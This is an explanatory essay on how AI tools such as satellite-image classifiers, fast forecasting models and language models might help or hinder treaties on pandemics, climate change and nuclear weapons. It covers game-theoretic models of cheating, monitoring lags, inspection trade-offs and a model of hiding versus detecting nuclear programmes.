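# How AI affects international cooperation on pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons

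## What cooperation on catastrophic risks requires and where AI enters

Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war are the usual examples of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale. Governments have tried to limit all three by treaty, with uneven results. As part of that effort, artificial intelligence (AI) now sorts satellite images, forecasts storms and outbreaks, and drafts and translates text for negotiators. The same governments, above all the United States and China, also compete over AI. Some researchers expect AI to make agreements easier to reach and check, and others expect it to make this harder. It may well help with some parts of the work and hinder others.

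Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has defined global catastrophic risks as those from events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It reserves the term existential risk for outcomes that would end in human extinction. Its examples of such threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war and sudden, severe changes to the climate. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens a large part of humanity across several continents. AI in military decision-making is one of the five risks it lists for 2026.

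No state can remove these dangers alone. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, a study of vaccination policy, points out that infectious disease and climate change both cross borders, and that no international body can force countries to keep the agreements they make. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, treats protection from pandemics, climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons as global public goods, which benefit a country whether or not it helped to pay for them. Barrett also sorts public goods by whose effort counts. Outbreak surveillance is roughly a weakest-link problem, since a new virus can spread unnoticed from whichever country watches least. Warming depends on everyone's emissions added together. Nuclear safety depends mostly on restraint, that is, on what states agree not to do. (The fit is loose. A vaccine is a pandemic good that one capable country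 can supply for all.)

All three risks therefore involve a collective action problem, in which every country would be better off if all cooperated but each gains by leaving the effort to others.

### Why each state is tempted to defect

The standard model of that temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Suppose two rival states have agreed to cap their missile forces. Each can keep to the limit or exceed it. The table gives State A's payoff first, then State B's.

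| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds the limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 for keeping it too and 5 for exceeding it. If B exceeds it, A gets 0 for keeping it and 1 for exceeding it. So A does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both exceed it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This can happen even if neither is malicious or knows what the other wants.

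In a single round only the order of the payoffs matters, but their sizes also matter when the game repeats, as it does between states that will face each other for decades. Suppose each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again, and gives the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. Keeping the limit forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), from one round at 5 and every later round at 1. Keeping it is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the temptation payoff (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P is the payoff when both defect (1). This assumes that each state immediately sees what the other did. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, so that the cheater collects 5 in both, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

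The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in two computer tournaments in the 1980s. Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both, and many people took this as proof that reciprocity can substitute for a world government. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the replays. They also found that the original field of 63 entries had been especially favourable to it. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation, but how well a strategy does depends a good deal on the strategies it plays against.

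### From shared facts to a response to cheating

The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out how states agree on a limit, because the two states in the table already have one to keep. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with a bargaining problem. Many possible treaties would leave everyone better off, but the parties disagree about which to sign. They face the monitoring and enforcement problem that the repeated dilemma describes only after they have settled this. The process can usefully be divided further into agreeing on the facts, bargaining over terms, securing participation, checking compliance and responding to violations.

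Scientific consensus helped the 1987 Montreal Protocol phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but other conditions helped too. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists among the reasons for its success strong scientific consensus about causes and solutions, reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, and benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries.

A round of tariff talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade is a clear example of bargaining, because governments had to settle whose tariffs would fall, and by how much, before there was anything to enforce. Fearon adds that a long future together makes a deal easier to enforce, but also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for longer.

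Any state can stay outside a treaty and still benefit from what its members achieve. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by threatening to restrict trade with non-parties, and *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the treaty's success to that threat.

Verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping an agreement. It is most developed in arms treaties; the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has its own international inspectors. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that independent inspection matters so much in disarmament because every state has a stake in whether any single state complies. Global health has nothing comparable. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* describes a system that relies on annual self-assessments, which governments can manipulate, and outside evaluations, which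 they can decline.

When a check finds a violation, somebody has to respond. Members of the World Trade Organization can bring claims against one another, and according to the antimicrobial resistance study, that system's strength comes from reciprocity, since each member has granted concessions in exchange for the others'. This is hard to copy elsewhere. For example, a country that responded to a neighbour's excess emissions by burning more coal would hurt every country, including itself.

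### Three kinds of AI

People use "AI" for quite different machines, and they bear on different parts of this process.

Classifiers sort sensor data into categories, which makes them well suited to verification. Engineers train them on labelled examples, such as satellite images with and without a methane plume, until they can label new images and attach a probability to each label. Classifiers can miss violations or raise false alarms. Lowering the probability cut-off for flagging a violation reduces misses but increases false alarms, so where to set it is a political choice in a treaty dispute.

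Fast models of weather and disease learn patterns from past records or from the output of slower physical simulations, then produce forecasts in a small fraction of the time those simulations take. They mainly help answer factual questions, such as where a flood will come, how far an outbreak will spread, and what a policy would change.

Language models can summarise a negotiating history, draft or translate a clause, propose a compromise, or play a party in a simulated negotiation. Developers can also connect them to other software so that they act as agents, carrying out a series of steps towards a goal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) reported that leading systems could query large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, generate realistic fake images and audio, and help plan operations with many steps, though unevenly.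 By the end of 2026 the strongest models were working as agents, alone and in large teams, and often completing software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. Negotiators are therefore seldom held back by a lack of skill at drafting or analysis, but they may still lack authority, trust or access to data.

### Two opposing claims

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that negotiations often miss the best available deal because time is short, there are many parties and nobody wants to reveal private information. It suggests that AI could search a large range of possible agreements and handle confidential information without disclosing it. AI could also improve monitoring, or serve as an arms inspector that does not leak what it sees. That would ease the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that proves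 compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an adversary. Very reliable systems might enforce some treaty provisions, which could help with the commitment problem, where parties cannot credibly promise what they will do later. The paper also warns that the same tools could help a small group seize power, and that commitment devices could start a race to extort rivals with credible threats.

Garcia (2026) argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that armed forces are adopting AI quickly because they fear falling behind, and that they keep their systems secret. Rivals who cannot see each other's systems assume the worst and build more. Faster analysis also gives leaders less time to stop and think. Garcia warns that AI in nuclear forces could cause more false alarms and weaken states' confidence in their second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A state that doubts its second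 strike has reason to want more weapons or to fire early.

Neither text measures an effect on any actual agreement. Forethought was describing tools that mostly did not exist yet, and Garcia reasons from the unreliability of machine learning and the habits of military rivals. Both could be right, because Forethought is largely discussing tools for shared use, while Garcia is largely discussing national military systems. In the missile game, Forethought's tools help the parties find a limit they can both accept and expose cheating sooner. The systems Garcia discusses raise T, because a lead in military AI is valuable, and a higher T raises the threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P).

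AI may also change the stakes. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and argues that AI may change all three. If AI makes a world without agreements more dangerous, P falls, and so does the threshold for cooperation. Fear of AI could therefore encourage states to cooperate even while competition over AI divides them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

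Researchers use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions. Fearon, for example, used it to show a flaw in the plausible argument that a longer shared future always helps cooperation. But theory cannot establish how large an effect is or whether real governments resemble the players in the model.

Experiments are better at isolating a cause, because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but their results are hard to apply to states. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups of players contributed money to avoid crossing a danger line whose exact position they did not know. Even when an early warning narrowed the uncertainty, groups did not pay the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. The paper suggests that uncertainty about a tipping point might have to shrink to somewhere between 30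 and 10 percent of its value before it prompts collective action, but acknowledges that such games cannot directly show how much precision would be needed for the real climate. The players also did not have to answer to parliaments and coal regions, as ministers do. Experiments on language models have the further problem of becoming outdated quickly, since a result from 2023 describes a model that few people still use.

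Systems already in use give firmer evidence about accuracy, cost and coverage. A detector can find methane leaks that older methods missed, but governments may not fix them. The supply of data can also fail. Some states refused to share data in past health emergencies, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*.

The diplomatic record shows what states did but does not separate the causes. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired without a successor in February 2026, during a race to build military AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup, rather than the AI race, as key obstacles to extending the treaty. It also credits concern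 about AI with creating momentum for cooperation and with modest progress in reducing nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. Great-power rivalry would have damaged arms control with or without AI, and no one can observe a world without AI to measure the difference it made.

Even a good compliance record can mislead, because states prefer treaties they expect to keep. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares such treaties to school orchestras that make few mistakes after their rehearsals are cut, because they have switched to easier music. The more important measure is the depth of cooperation, which the paper defines as how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger threats against cheating. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent.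 The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

A new AI monitor might therefore correctly report that nearly every signatory is meeting its emissions target, even though the targets only match what those countries had already planned to emit. To show that the monitor improved cooperation, one would need to know how far emissions fell below those planned levels and how much of that drop would have happened with the old instruments.

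## Theory: when better monitoring helps an agreement and when it blocks one

Monitoring can deter cheating only where a state would gain by cheating, as both states would in the missile game. The value of better monitoring depends on how long the cheating would otherwise go unnoticed and on what else the monitoring reveals to the rival.

### How soon cheating has to come to light

Let each round of the game last a year. Suppose A starts to exceed the limit, B finds out after k years, and B then gives up on the limit for good. A collects T for k years and P in every year after that, instead of R throughout. With δ again as the weight on the next round, the two choices are worth:

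- keeping the limit: R/(1 − δ)
- exceeding it: [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ)

Keeping the limit is at least as good when R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. For a state with δ = 0.7, a one-year lag gives 0.7, so the agreement holds, but a two-year lag gives 0.49, so it just fails. A two-year lag is realistic, because official emissions inventories usually describe a year that ended about that long ago. An AI system that cut the lag from two years to one would make this agreement hold. For a more patient state, with δ = 0.9, the same system would make no difference, because that state keeps the limit even with a six-year lag (0.9^6 is about 0.53).

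The lag runs until B responds, which can be long after a sensor picks something up, because analysts have to confirm the finding and ministers have to believe it and agree on what to do. The state with δ = 0.7 can be trusted with a total lag of up to about 23 months. If analysis takes 12 months and politics another 14, the agreement fails, but software that does the analysis in one month would save it. If politics alone takes 30 months, faster analysis can't save the agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) makes a similar point about treaties to limit AI itself: a monitor that flags a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning.

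A higher T shortens the lag that an agreement can survive. If a secret lead in AI-guided weapons raised T from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the patient state would tolerate a lag of only two years, down from six.

Real monitors miss things as well as being slow. If B has a chance q of catching the cheating in any given year, A keeps the limit when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)].

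With the original payoffs, the minimum yearly chance of detection that deters cheating is about 43 percent for the state with δ = 0.7 and 11 percent for the one with δ = 0.9. A monitor can therefore deter cheating even if it would miss much of it.

False alarms also make an agreement less valuable. For the patient state, a permanent deal with no false alarms is worth 30 and no deal is worth 10. If each year brings a 5 percent chance that a false alarm ends the deal forever, the deal's value drops to about 24, which removes nearly a third of the gain. This overstates the damage, because actual governments would probably argue over the alarm before ending the deal. But a classifier tuned to catch every violation could still harm an agreement more than a less sensitive one, because it would raise more false alarms.

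### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain why states mostly don't open their bases to one another, even if detection is what keeps agreements alive. In its model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A offers B a settlement of their dispute. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. A can respond to arming with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, though each would also hurt A. Under an arms control deal, A makes more generous offers as long as it sees no arming.

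In this model, access makes A more likely to notice if B arms, but it also improves A's prospects in a fight, because inspectors who come to count missiles also see how the base is guarded. A deal therefore requires enough access to keep B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum access needed to prevent cheating is higher than the maximum at which A would keep the deal, no level of access works. This is the formal version of the transparency-security trade-off.

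Coe and Vaynman also prove that if access revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a cheater ends up where it would have been with no deal, with B arming and A responding, so both sides do better by avoiding the expense. The same result holds in the repeated game, because as the lag k shrinks to zero, δ^k rises to 1, which is above any possible threshold. On this account, arms control is rare because of the side effects of monitoring, rather than distrust as such.

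A state does not need access to another state's facilities if it can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because it feared they would expose its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers still limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could watch with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means.

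Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the findings to organise its overthrow. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much the cases matter, but not how much of the spending was caused by the trade-off between monitoring and security, and the cases also involved considerable ordinary hostility.

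### How AI can open the window or close it

An example with invented numbers illustrates what AI could do. Suppose B opens a share of its military sites to A's inspectors. A needs a 43 percent chance each year of catching B if B cheats, as in the calculation above for δ = 0.7. Suppose also that A would be tempted to attack if it could locate more than 30 percent of B's missiles.

| Method of analysis | Added chance of catching cheating, per 10% of sites opened | Missiles located, per 10% of sites opened | Access A needs | Access B can safely give | Deal possible? |
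|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | 10 points | 8% | 43% | 38% | No |
| AI improves detection | 15 points | 8% | 29% | 38% | Yes |
| AI improves detection and targeting | 15 points | 12% | 29% | 25% | No |
| AI improves detection, and filters remove location data | 15 points | 4% | 29% | 75% | Yes |

In the second row, AI makes it possible to detect more with less access, so a deal becomes possible. In the third, the same software is also better at finding missiles in the inspection data, and a deal is again impossible. As long as detection and exposure both grow in proportion to access, a deal requires a ratio of detection to exposure of at least 43/30, or about 1.43. Existing methods give 10/8, or 1.25, and AI that increases both by half leaves that ratio unchanged. A more powerful monitor helps the agreement only if it improves detection by more than it improves targeting.

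In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) applies this reasoning to emerging technologies, including small satellites and AI, and argues that better monitoring tools do not always make arms control easier. She proposes judging each technology by how much it lets a state see on its own, whether a state can show that it controls the information monitoring produces, and how the technology affects concealment.

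Small satellites do well on the first count. They pass over often, and a state needs nobody's permission to use them, so some agreements might not need inspectors. They look worse on the second count, because the observed country cannot check what else the observer does with the images, and frequent images of roads and garrisons would also be useful for tracking mobile missile launchers. AI makes the images more useful for both checking compliance and tracking launchers. It is more promising in systems that process data on site and release only an answer about compliance. On the third count, the effect of AI could go either way, since a state can use it to improve its own decoys as well as to detect its rival's. A middle course is for states to make it easier for one another's remote sensors to observe them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes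 such "cooperative technical means" for nuclear forces.

The last row of the table depends on what Daley calls filterability. A monitoring channel is filterable if the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else the data might reveal, and if the inspected state can verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Daley regards it as conjecture whether such a channel would hold up against a determined government. He also points to a difficulty the table does not show, which is that data lasts while analysis improves. A state deciding what to hand over therefore has to consider what its rival could infer from it in ten years, with better systems. The number of missiles located per site opened can rise after the treaty enters into force, even without new inspections. A state that expects this will offer less access at the start, which leaves its rival less certain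 and inclined to demand more.

The 43 percent in the table came from a formula, but in a real negotiation politicians choose the figure. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they had not derived either number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Better instruments would have reduced the uncertainty, but opponents of a complete ban could still have treated whatever remained as a reason to reject one.

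### Which technologies states can monitor safely

The severity of the trade-off depends on what states are trying to limit. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more than they should when integration is high.

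The worst combination is low distinguishability with high integration, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. Anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. Inspections might have resolved the ambiguity, but by then satellites served so much of the American military and economy that Washington considered the disclosure an unacceptable risk, and three rounds of talks failed.

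Civilian and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, since they use many of the same facilities. But nuclear work is separate from most other military activity, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the military. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but they raised no wider security objection.

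Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. They coded 23 of the 29 as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. The result is impressive, but the coding is a little generous. Motor vehicles, for example, count as strong support because no agreement limits them, though the study lists no attempt to reach one. Vaynman also argues, in a 2026 book, that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can itself make agreements possible and affects how intrusive they are.

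A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the mid-1960s because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and weapons, and refused the inspections that could have told them apart. By the 1970s the United States had dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides limited their long-range missiles in the SALT agreements. Coe and Vaynman explain the change mainly by better monitoring from outside. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles had come to look different from space rockets, because missiles now stood in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. If Coe and Vaynman are right, AI that reads satellite images better could make new agreements possible. If the change in the missiles' appearance mattered more, better image analysis would help less, because it cannot distinguish weapons from civilian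 technology that looks the same.

States might also want to limit AI itself, and Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about that. Military AI will probably look just like civilian AI, and it will be everywhere. A treaty based on counting missiles could still work, but one that restricts the software inside them would fall into the dead zone.

### A model of the race between hiding and finding

So far the monitor has improved while the cheater stood still. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, let both improve. Their Relative Advantage Index is

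RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P(t) is how well a state could hide a nuclear weapons programme at time t (a different P from the payoff above) and D(t) is how well the rest of the world could find it. The units are arbitrary. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, for an index of −30, to reflect a general view that detection is ahead today. They offer the model as a way of organising the question and do not claim to predict anything.

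P grows along a smooth S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. They reason that companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial customers, and any benefit to a secret weapons programme is a by-product. D grows in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade detection after a shock. For instance, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to broader inspection powers for the IAEA. Between shocks, promising tools can go unused for years while officials argue over sovereignty, secrecy and validation. In the baseline, D therefore rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the alternative, a crash programme adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and also makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

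The index then sets the chance of catching a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The chance of detection is 98 percent when detection leads by 10 points, 55 percent when detection and hiding are level, and 12 percent when hiding leads by 10 points. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt worldwide every 20 years on average. In a second version, which they call opportunistic, attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding is far ahead. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

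| Scenario, with doubling time of P | Baseline upgrades | Crash programme | Opportunistic, baseline upgrades | Opportunistic, crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI, 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 attempts means a 76 percent chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection can contain the risk if AI improves moderately. If it improves very fast, they place more emphasis on controlling the technology itself and on reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

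Much of this comes from the assumptions, as some arithmetic on the published equations shows. Detection is almost all-or-nothing, so the risk depends mainly on the date when hiding (P) overtakes finding (D). Without opportunism, the ten-year risk is close to 0.045 multiplied by the number of years in which P is ahead of D. That period is 3.7 years under Limited AI, which gives a risk of 0.17, and 8.9 years under Transformative AI, which gives 0.40.

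P must eventually overtake D, because P can rise to 120 while D never exceeds 59, or 82 with the crash programme. The most encouraging result in the table, the 0.00 for Limited AI, depends on ending the count at ten years. P passes 82 about four months later. With no further upgrades, the expected number over 15 years would be roughly 0.2.

If D grows smoothly like P, with the same rate and ceiling, it stays ahead because it starts ahead, and the index never turns positive. The risk nearly vanishes in the two slower scenarios. In the fastest, it falls from 0.40 to about 0.13, and it stays that high only because both curves end up close to the ceiling. Most of the risk therefore comes from the assumption that detection improves in occasional steps.

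That assumption reasonably describes the past, but it is a weak basis for forecasting because commercial demand also improves imaging satellites and the AI that interprets their pictures. Allison and Herzog acknowledge this when they describe the tools inspectors already use. The growth of P is also uncertain. The seven-month doubling time describes how quickly some AI capabilities have grown, but doubling a model's performance on software tasks does not make a large building twice as hard to detect. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), argues that such technologies do not independently help or hinder proliferation. States have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because so many people already know how to use it, and they cite the hobby drone racers who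 became the core of Ukraine's military drone force.

In the model, inspectors also get only one chance to catch each programme, whereas real programmes run for years. If the 10 percent minimum were an annual chance, inspectors would find an eight-year programme 57 percent of the time. Under the article's own formula, raising that minimum to 15 percent lowers the miss rate only from 90 to 85 percent, which cuts the risk by about 6 percent, although the article describes this change as halving the risk in the fastest scenarios.

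The opportunistic version depends on how many extra attempts states would make if they felt safe from discovery, which nobody has measured. Allison and Herzog assume that these extra attempts would equal three times the normal rate. If they equalled the normal rate, the 1.44 in the fastest scenario would fall to about 0.75, and if they were five times the normal rate, it would rise to about 2.1. That range is wider than the whole effect of the crash programme, and a state's place in it depends more on its enemies and allies than on anyone's sensors.

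## Theory: participation, shared forecasts and commitments made through AI

Monitoring can detect a violation only if a state has made a commitment. A country that stays out of a climate treaty does not violate it by burning coal, even if satellites detect the emissions. Scott Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements, which each party prefers to join and keep without an outside enforcer, is mainly about the decision to join.

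### Why treaties attract few members when much is at stake

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes the usual model. Each country first decides on its own whether to join. The members then choose the emission cuts that are best for them as a group, and the outsiders do what is best for themselves. The treaty is self-enforcing if no country wants to join, leave or rewrite the terms.

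*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) analyses a version with identical countries. Each member cuts its emissions more as the group grows, because the group takes account of the benefit to every member. In convenient units, each member of a group of m countries cuts its emissions by m − 1, at a cost of (m − 1)²/2, and every unit cut is worth 1 to each other country. A member therefore gains (m − 1)²/2 overall. If it leaves, it cuts nothing and still gains (m − 1)(m − 2) from the remaining members, who each cut one unit less without it.

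| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |
| 20 | 180.5 | 342 |

In the model, a country does at least as well by staying in an emissions treaty as by leaving it only if the treaty has three members or fewer. With 20 countries, a three-member treaty achieves about 3 percent of the gain from full cooperation. These results hold even if emissions do more damage, because the values of staying and leaving rise in the same proportion.

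The number three depends on how costs rise with each cut. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998), the stable number varies with the problem, and sometimes even 200 countries can cooperate. Suppose 100 countries can each make a single cut that is worth 1 to every country, itself included. If the cut costs 10.5, the treaty settles at eleven members. If one left, the other ten would no longer gain by cutting and would stop, so all eleven have a reason to stay. A twelfth country would do better to stay out, since it benefits from the members' cuts anyway. Each member gains 0.5, whereas every country would gain 89.5 if all 100 made the cut. If the cut costs 99.5, the treaty works only if all 100 countries join. They do, but each still gains only 0.5. Barrett concludes that nearly universal treaties sustain themselves only when there is little to gain from cooperation.

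Barrett also concludes that free riding by outsiders, rather than cheating by members, limits cooperation. Harstad thinks cheating is arguably the harder problem, because members cut less when a country stays out, while a secret cheater benefits from their full cuts until they notice. In his repeated game, better monitoring allows deeper cuts. With δ = 0.6 and a treaty that ends for good once someone is caught, his formula implies that members can sustain about 55 percent of the ideal cut if the yearly chance of detection is 25 percent, and 86 percent if it is 50 percent. Better monitoring therefore improves a treaty for its members, but their deeper cuts also make staying out more attractive.

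Canada's record under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped rich countries' emissions, shows how little detection can matter. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its target, and that its government had openly given up on meeting it. Canada withdrew from the treaty in 2011. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to secure participation, compliance and deep cuts together, and that trying to strengthen one tends to weaken another. When the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, for instance, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land before ratifying.

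Actual treaties are often much larger than the model predicts. Kyoto's caps covered 37 countries, and the 2015 Paris Agreement has 195 signatories. But Paris lets each country choose its own pledge, so its size is weak evidence of how much its members gave up. Pavlova and de Zeeuw find that large coalitions can be stable when countries differ, though the countries that make them large contribute little.

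Some versions of the theory are more hopeful. In Harstad's example, a group of five can hold if countries expect one departure to set off others. If one country left, the remaining four would shrink to three, and the country that left first would get only 6 instead of the 8 it gets by staying. Trade restrictions can also change the incentives, as they did for the ozone layer. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which countries do better by joining if enough others join. The AI search for possible agreements that Forethought proposes might find a package that negotiators had missed, but every member would still need a reason to stay in it.

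### Forecasts of a common danger

AI could also change what states believe they face. Forethought suggests that trusted forecasting systems with strong track records could bring the parties' expectations closer together. How much this helps depends on what the systems forecast.

Barrett's 2013 paper analyses a game in which six players have €40 each. If they contribute €120 between them, they keep the rest of their money. If they fall short, each has a 90 percent chance of losing everything. A treaty asks each player for €20. If one withdraws, the other five do best to pay €84 in total, which leaves the quitter to pay the missing €36 or accept the 90 percent risk. Either way, the quitter can expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 for staying in, so the risk of losing everything is enough to keep players in the treaty.

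This works because everyone knows how much the group must pay to avoid disaster. Suppose instead that the amount could be anywhere between €100 and €140, with equal probability. If a player with €20 left pays one more euro, the lower chance of disaster is worth 45 cents to that player and €2.70 to the group as a whole. Each player would therefore again rather leave the payment to others. The range would have to shrink to a width of about €17 before every player would willingly pay enough to make the group safe.

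Barrett finds that uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe has little effect on coordination as long as the expected loss is large, but that coordination usually collapses when the threshold that triggers the catastrophe is uncertain. An AI model that located the tipping point of an ice sheet would therefore do more for participation than one that improved estimates of future flood losses. But Barrett thinks much of the uncertainty about such thresholds cannot be reduced.

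Pandemic containment has a different structure, which *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) models as a weakest-link game. If a forecast identified the least careful country, the others would know where to send help. But Caparrós and Finus argue that unequal countries also face a cooperation problem, so agreeing on where the danger lies would not be enough.

### Forecasts that reveal winners and losers

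A forecast can also damage a treaty if states learn from it how their interests differ. Scholars of constitutions and environmental treaties call it a "veil of uncertainty" when the parties don't know how a rule will affect them individually, and so have reason to choose one that is good on average.

Suppose that warming will cost one of two countries 12 and bring the other a gain of 2, and each country thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Each then expects to lose 5 on average. A treaty that prevents the warming costs each of them 3, so both sign. If an accurate forecast comes out before they sign, the future winner refuses, because it would give up a gain of 2 and also pay 3. The treaty would save the loser 9, so it could still pay the winner between 5 and 9 to take part, but the two would now have to bargain over the amount.

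For climate change, the veil is still partly in place. Barrett (2008) notes that gradual warming would create winners as well as losers, while a catastrophe such as the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet would harm most states. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) discusses estimates of what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs each country. Under one set of assumptions, Russia, Canada, Germany and France benefit from extra emissions, but when long-run effects are included, they are among the countries that lose most. Better models might therefore reveal a common danger or give several large economies a reason to delay.

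States can limit the damage by signing early and letting the terms adjust. Harstad shows that if later shocks are verifiable, a treaty can tie its emission caps to them and run indefinitely; otherwise, its members have to renegotiate from time to time. AI measurements that every party accepted could make more shocks verifiable, so states could agree on a formula for adjusting the caps while they were still uncertain who the winners would be, although a country that later learned it was a winner might still leave.

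### Why states fail to make deals that would benefit both

Fearon explains why bargaining can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. One reason, from his earlier work on the causes of war, is private information. Each state knows better than its rival what terms it would accept, and has an incentive to appear tougher than it is.

Fearon expects patient states to hold out for better terms, and a simple calculation shows when they will. Suppose there are two possible treaties, one worth 6 a year to A and 4 to B, the other the reverse. Without a treaty, both get nothing. If A holds out for a year, it loses the 4 it could have had at once, but B may give in and leave A with 6 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, A never gains by holding out. With δ = 0.9, it gains if it thinks B is more than 22 percent likely to give in. B can reason in the same way, so two patient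 states may spend years without a treaty, even though they would be good at keeping one. AI monitoring that made treaties last longer would also give states more reason to hold out for better terms.

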